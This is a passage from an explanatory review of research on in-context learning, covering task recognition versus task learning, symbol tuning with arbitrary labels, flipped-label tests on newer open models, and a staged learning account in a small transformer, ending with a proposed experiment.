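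Increasing the number of demonstrations (k) beyond 8 barely raised scores either, whether the labels were right or random. The researchers suggest that a few demonstrations are enough to show the format and the label words, and that more would help mainly if the model were learning how inputs relate to labels.

### Recognising a known task or learning a new one

Larger models do learn new links between inputs and labels. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition, in which the demonstrations only help a model identify a task it already knows, from task learning, in which it picks up a link it has not seen before. They compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets:

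- The ordinary prompt had correct labels, so a model could use both abilities.
- The random prompt had the usual label words in random places, so only recognition could help.
- The abstract prompt had no instructions and used numbers, letters or symbols as labels, with a new assignment for every test question. A model could do well only by learning the assignment.

The experiments covered untuned models from three families, with 350 million to 175 billion weights. Scores on random prompts stayed roughly flat with larger models and more demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above guessing with eight demonstrations. On abstract prompts, small models gained almost nothing from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and Meta's 66-billion-weight OPT model did as well on abstract prompts as on ordinary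 ones.

The benefit of a larger k therefore depends on the model's size. This may also explain why Huang and colleagues' BERT models, with at most 336 million weights, needed so little data from each task, because a model that can only recognise tasks gains little from details. This explanation is a guess, because meta-training might teach a small model to learn new links, as changing labels did in the MetaICL experiment.

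Pan and colleagues point out that the two abilities are not clearly separate. A model that assigns "7" to praise might be learning a new rule, or it might recognise that the examples differ in sentiment and learn only which number means positive and which means negative. Results with abstract labels were weaker on natural language inference, which requires a harder distinction. This fits the second possibility.

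Two later studies also support the distinction. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during ordinary training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, studied models with 3 to 34 billion weights. They scored each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, on how much its output concerns the label words at all and on how much it favours the correct label over the others. Different heads scored highest on the two measures.

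Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, mostly belonged to the recognition group. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average within the top 20% for recognition, but only within the top 50% for learning. So copying from the demonstrations mainly helps the model identify which labels are available.

### Training on arbitrary symbols

The largest test of meta-training with changing labels is *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, by Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) at Google. They took Flan-PaLM models already instruction-tuned on about 1,800 tasks and trained them further on 22 classification datasets, with no instructions and with labels chosen at random from about 30,000 numbers, words and letter combinations. They then tested the models on 11 unseen datasets with four demonstrations per label, where guessing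 would score 42.4%.

| Model size | Meaningful labels and an instruction | New arbitrary labels, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 63.9 → 57.6 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Before symbol tuning, the smallest model did barely better than chance when it could rely only on the demonstrations. Training on 1,800 tasks had not taught it to find a rule from examples, but symbol tuning on 22 datasets with arbitrary labels partly did. Symbol tuning also made that model worse on prompts with meaningful labels, probably because it had learned to disregard what the labels mean. The larger models did not get worse on those prompts.

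Symbol tuning also improved accuracy on list problems, such as removing the last element of a list, although none of the training data involved lists or algorithms. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points for the 8-billion-weight model, 11.1 for the 62-billion one and 3.6 for the largest. A model that had learned only the contents of its 22 datasets could not have improved this way, so the result is good evidence that the models learned a skill that carries over between tasks. Part of the gain may still come from the models getting used to prompts without instructions.

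Scores generally rose as the researchers trained the models on more datasets, although the gains tapered off, and the 62-billion-weight models benefited more than the smallest one. Training on one dataset was enough for a large improvement on arbitrary labels, but training on only one or two made the models worse when the labels were meaningful.

A single dataset could do so much partly because changing its labels creates many tasks. With two classes and 30,000 symbols, there are about 900 million ways to assign the labels. If each input-output rule counts as a task, T is enormous even with one dataset, but every rule splits the inputs into the same two groups. This training probably teaches a model to work out from the examples which symbol goes with which group, while training on more datasets teaches it to work out how to split the inputs.

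Wei, Hou and colleagues also tested flipped labels, where the demonstrations consistently mark praise as "negative" and the correct answer follows the demonstrations. Instruction-tuned models scored far below chance because they kept using the labels' usual meanings. Symbol tuning raised accuracy by 26.5 to 34 points, depending on the model's size, but only to about chance on average, so the models relied less on the usual meanings but did not reliably use the new ones.

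### Newer open models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that more recent models still depend heavily on the labels in the prompt. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six untuned models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as deciding whether a description fits a dog or a cat. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", the models got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right, compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were balanced. When one of the eight had the label "dog", Qwen3-8B got 42% of the dog descriptions right, up from 0%.

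In another test, the labels were five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". The four models Liu tested this way put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu takes this as a sign that models retrieve answers from the labels shown and do not infer a task. But a careful learner would probably also answer with one of the five words, since every example did. The result shows that the models pick up the set of possible answers, but it doesn't show what else they learn.

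Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that they cannot override the meaning of labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero. However, this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model.

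With no demonstrations, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified 90.4% of film reviews correctly. With eight demonstrations whose labels had been flipped, it gave the flipped label for 52.6% of the reviews, even though the prompt also included an instruction to classify the sentiment in the usual way. The effect grew steadily from one demonstration to eight, so eight may have been too few to show the full effect.

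In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models, including some that are not transformers, learned flipped labels on text-understanding tasks. Whether a model can follow a new rule evidently depends on the task as well as the model's size. Niu et al. (2025) argue in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that in-context learning is more than memory of the training text but less than an independent symbolic algorithm. The models in Liu's and Krishna Kumar's tests are small by the standards of 2026, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that larger ones would follow new labels more readily.

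### Three stages in a small transformer

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, studied how a small network learns to use examples during in-context meta-training. Each task is a table that assigns one of 32 labels to each of 64 kinds of item. A prompt shows four items with their labels from one table, then a fifth item without its label. The fifth item is never among the first four, so the network cannot copy the answer. It has to store the tables in its weights and use the four labeled items to tell which table applies.

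With three tables, a transformer with two attention layers learned this in three stages:

| Stage | What the network uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the question alone | 30–40% |
| 2 | the question and the labels in the prompt | about 75% |
| 3 | the question and the complete pairs | 100% |

In the first stage, the network has learned the three possible labels for the item but cannot identify which table is in use, so it is right about a third of the time.

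The second stage is more surprising, because labels without their items seem to say little. Take a simpler case with two tables in which each label belongs to only one item. Suppose the label for "cup" is 5 in table A and 2 in table B. If a 2 appears in the prompt, it belongs to some other item, so table B cannot be in use and the answer is 5. With K kinds of item and four demonstrations, such a clue appears with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the network has to guess between two labels. Its accuracy should therefore be

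$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{2}{K-1}$$

That gives 79% for 8 kinds of item and 56% for 32. Minegishi and colleagues found almost exactly these accuracies in networks they restricted to the second stage.

Minegishi and colleagues also shuffled the labels among the four demonstrations. Accuracy on these scrambled prompts rose when the network reached the second stage, since shuffling does not affect a network that uses only the labels. This could explain Min, Lyu and colleagues' results, although nobody has shown that their models work this way. In GPT-2 XL, Minegishi and colleagues did find a pattern like the third stage, in which earlier layers connected each label with its review and later layers attended from the question to the labels.

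Adding tasks made learning slower. As the number of tables rose from 3 to 18, accuracy in the first stage fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tables, and the next jump came later. Longer prompts made learning easier. With up to 8 demonstrations the network still went through several stages, but with 16 or more it went straight to using the complete pairs. The early stages also disappeared when items of the same kind varied more, which made them harder to memorise.

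In this experiment, the network learns both the contents of its tasks and how to use examples. It has to store every table in its weights, so demonstrations could not make up for items left out of training. The number of examples per task would therefore matter a great deal, unlike in Huang and colleagues' runs. The network is also never given a new table, so even its last stage is a version of the memorising solution.

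### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No study has yet reduced the number of tasks and the number of examples while also changing the labels. The MetaICL collection would suit such an experiment because its classification tasks allow random labels. Researchers could train on 5 or 30 of the 43 training tasks, with 20, 50 or 400 examples each, and with either the original labels or changing ones. Five random draws of tasks for each of these 12 combinations would require 60 training runs. Min and colleagues needed 4.5 hours on eight graphics processors for one run, so the whole experiment would take about 11 days on the same machine.

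Four tests of each model would then distinguish what it had learned:

| Test | Only the format | Finding the rule | Each task's contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from the training tasks, no demonstrations | low | low | high, rising with N |
| Unseen tasks, correct demonstrations | same gain for 5 and 30 tasks | gain rises with T | gain only on targets like a training task |
| Unseen tasks, shuffled labels | no change | large loss | no change |
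| Unseen tasks, random words as labels | guessing | above guessing, rising with T | guessing |

The first test makes sense only for models trained on the original labels, since without demonstrations a model cannot guess labels that change. The 20-example runs matter most for the question of contents because, by the calculation above, a simple rule becomes hard to learn at around 30 examples. Repeating the experiment with a model of several billion weights would show whether small models learn mainly the format because of how they are trained or because they are small.
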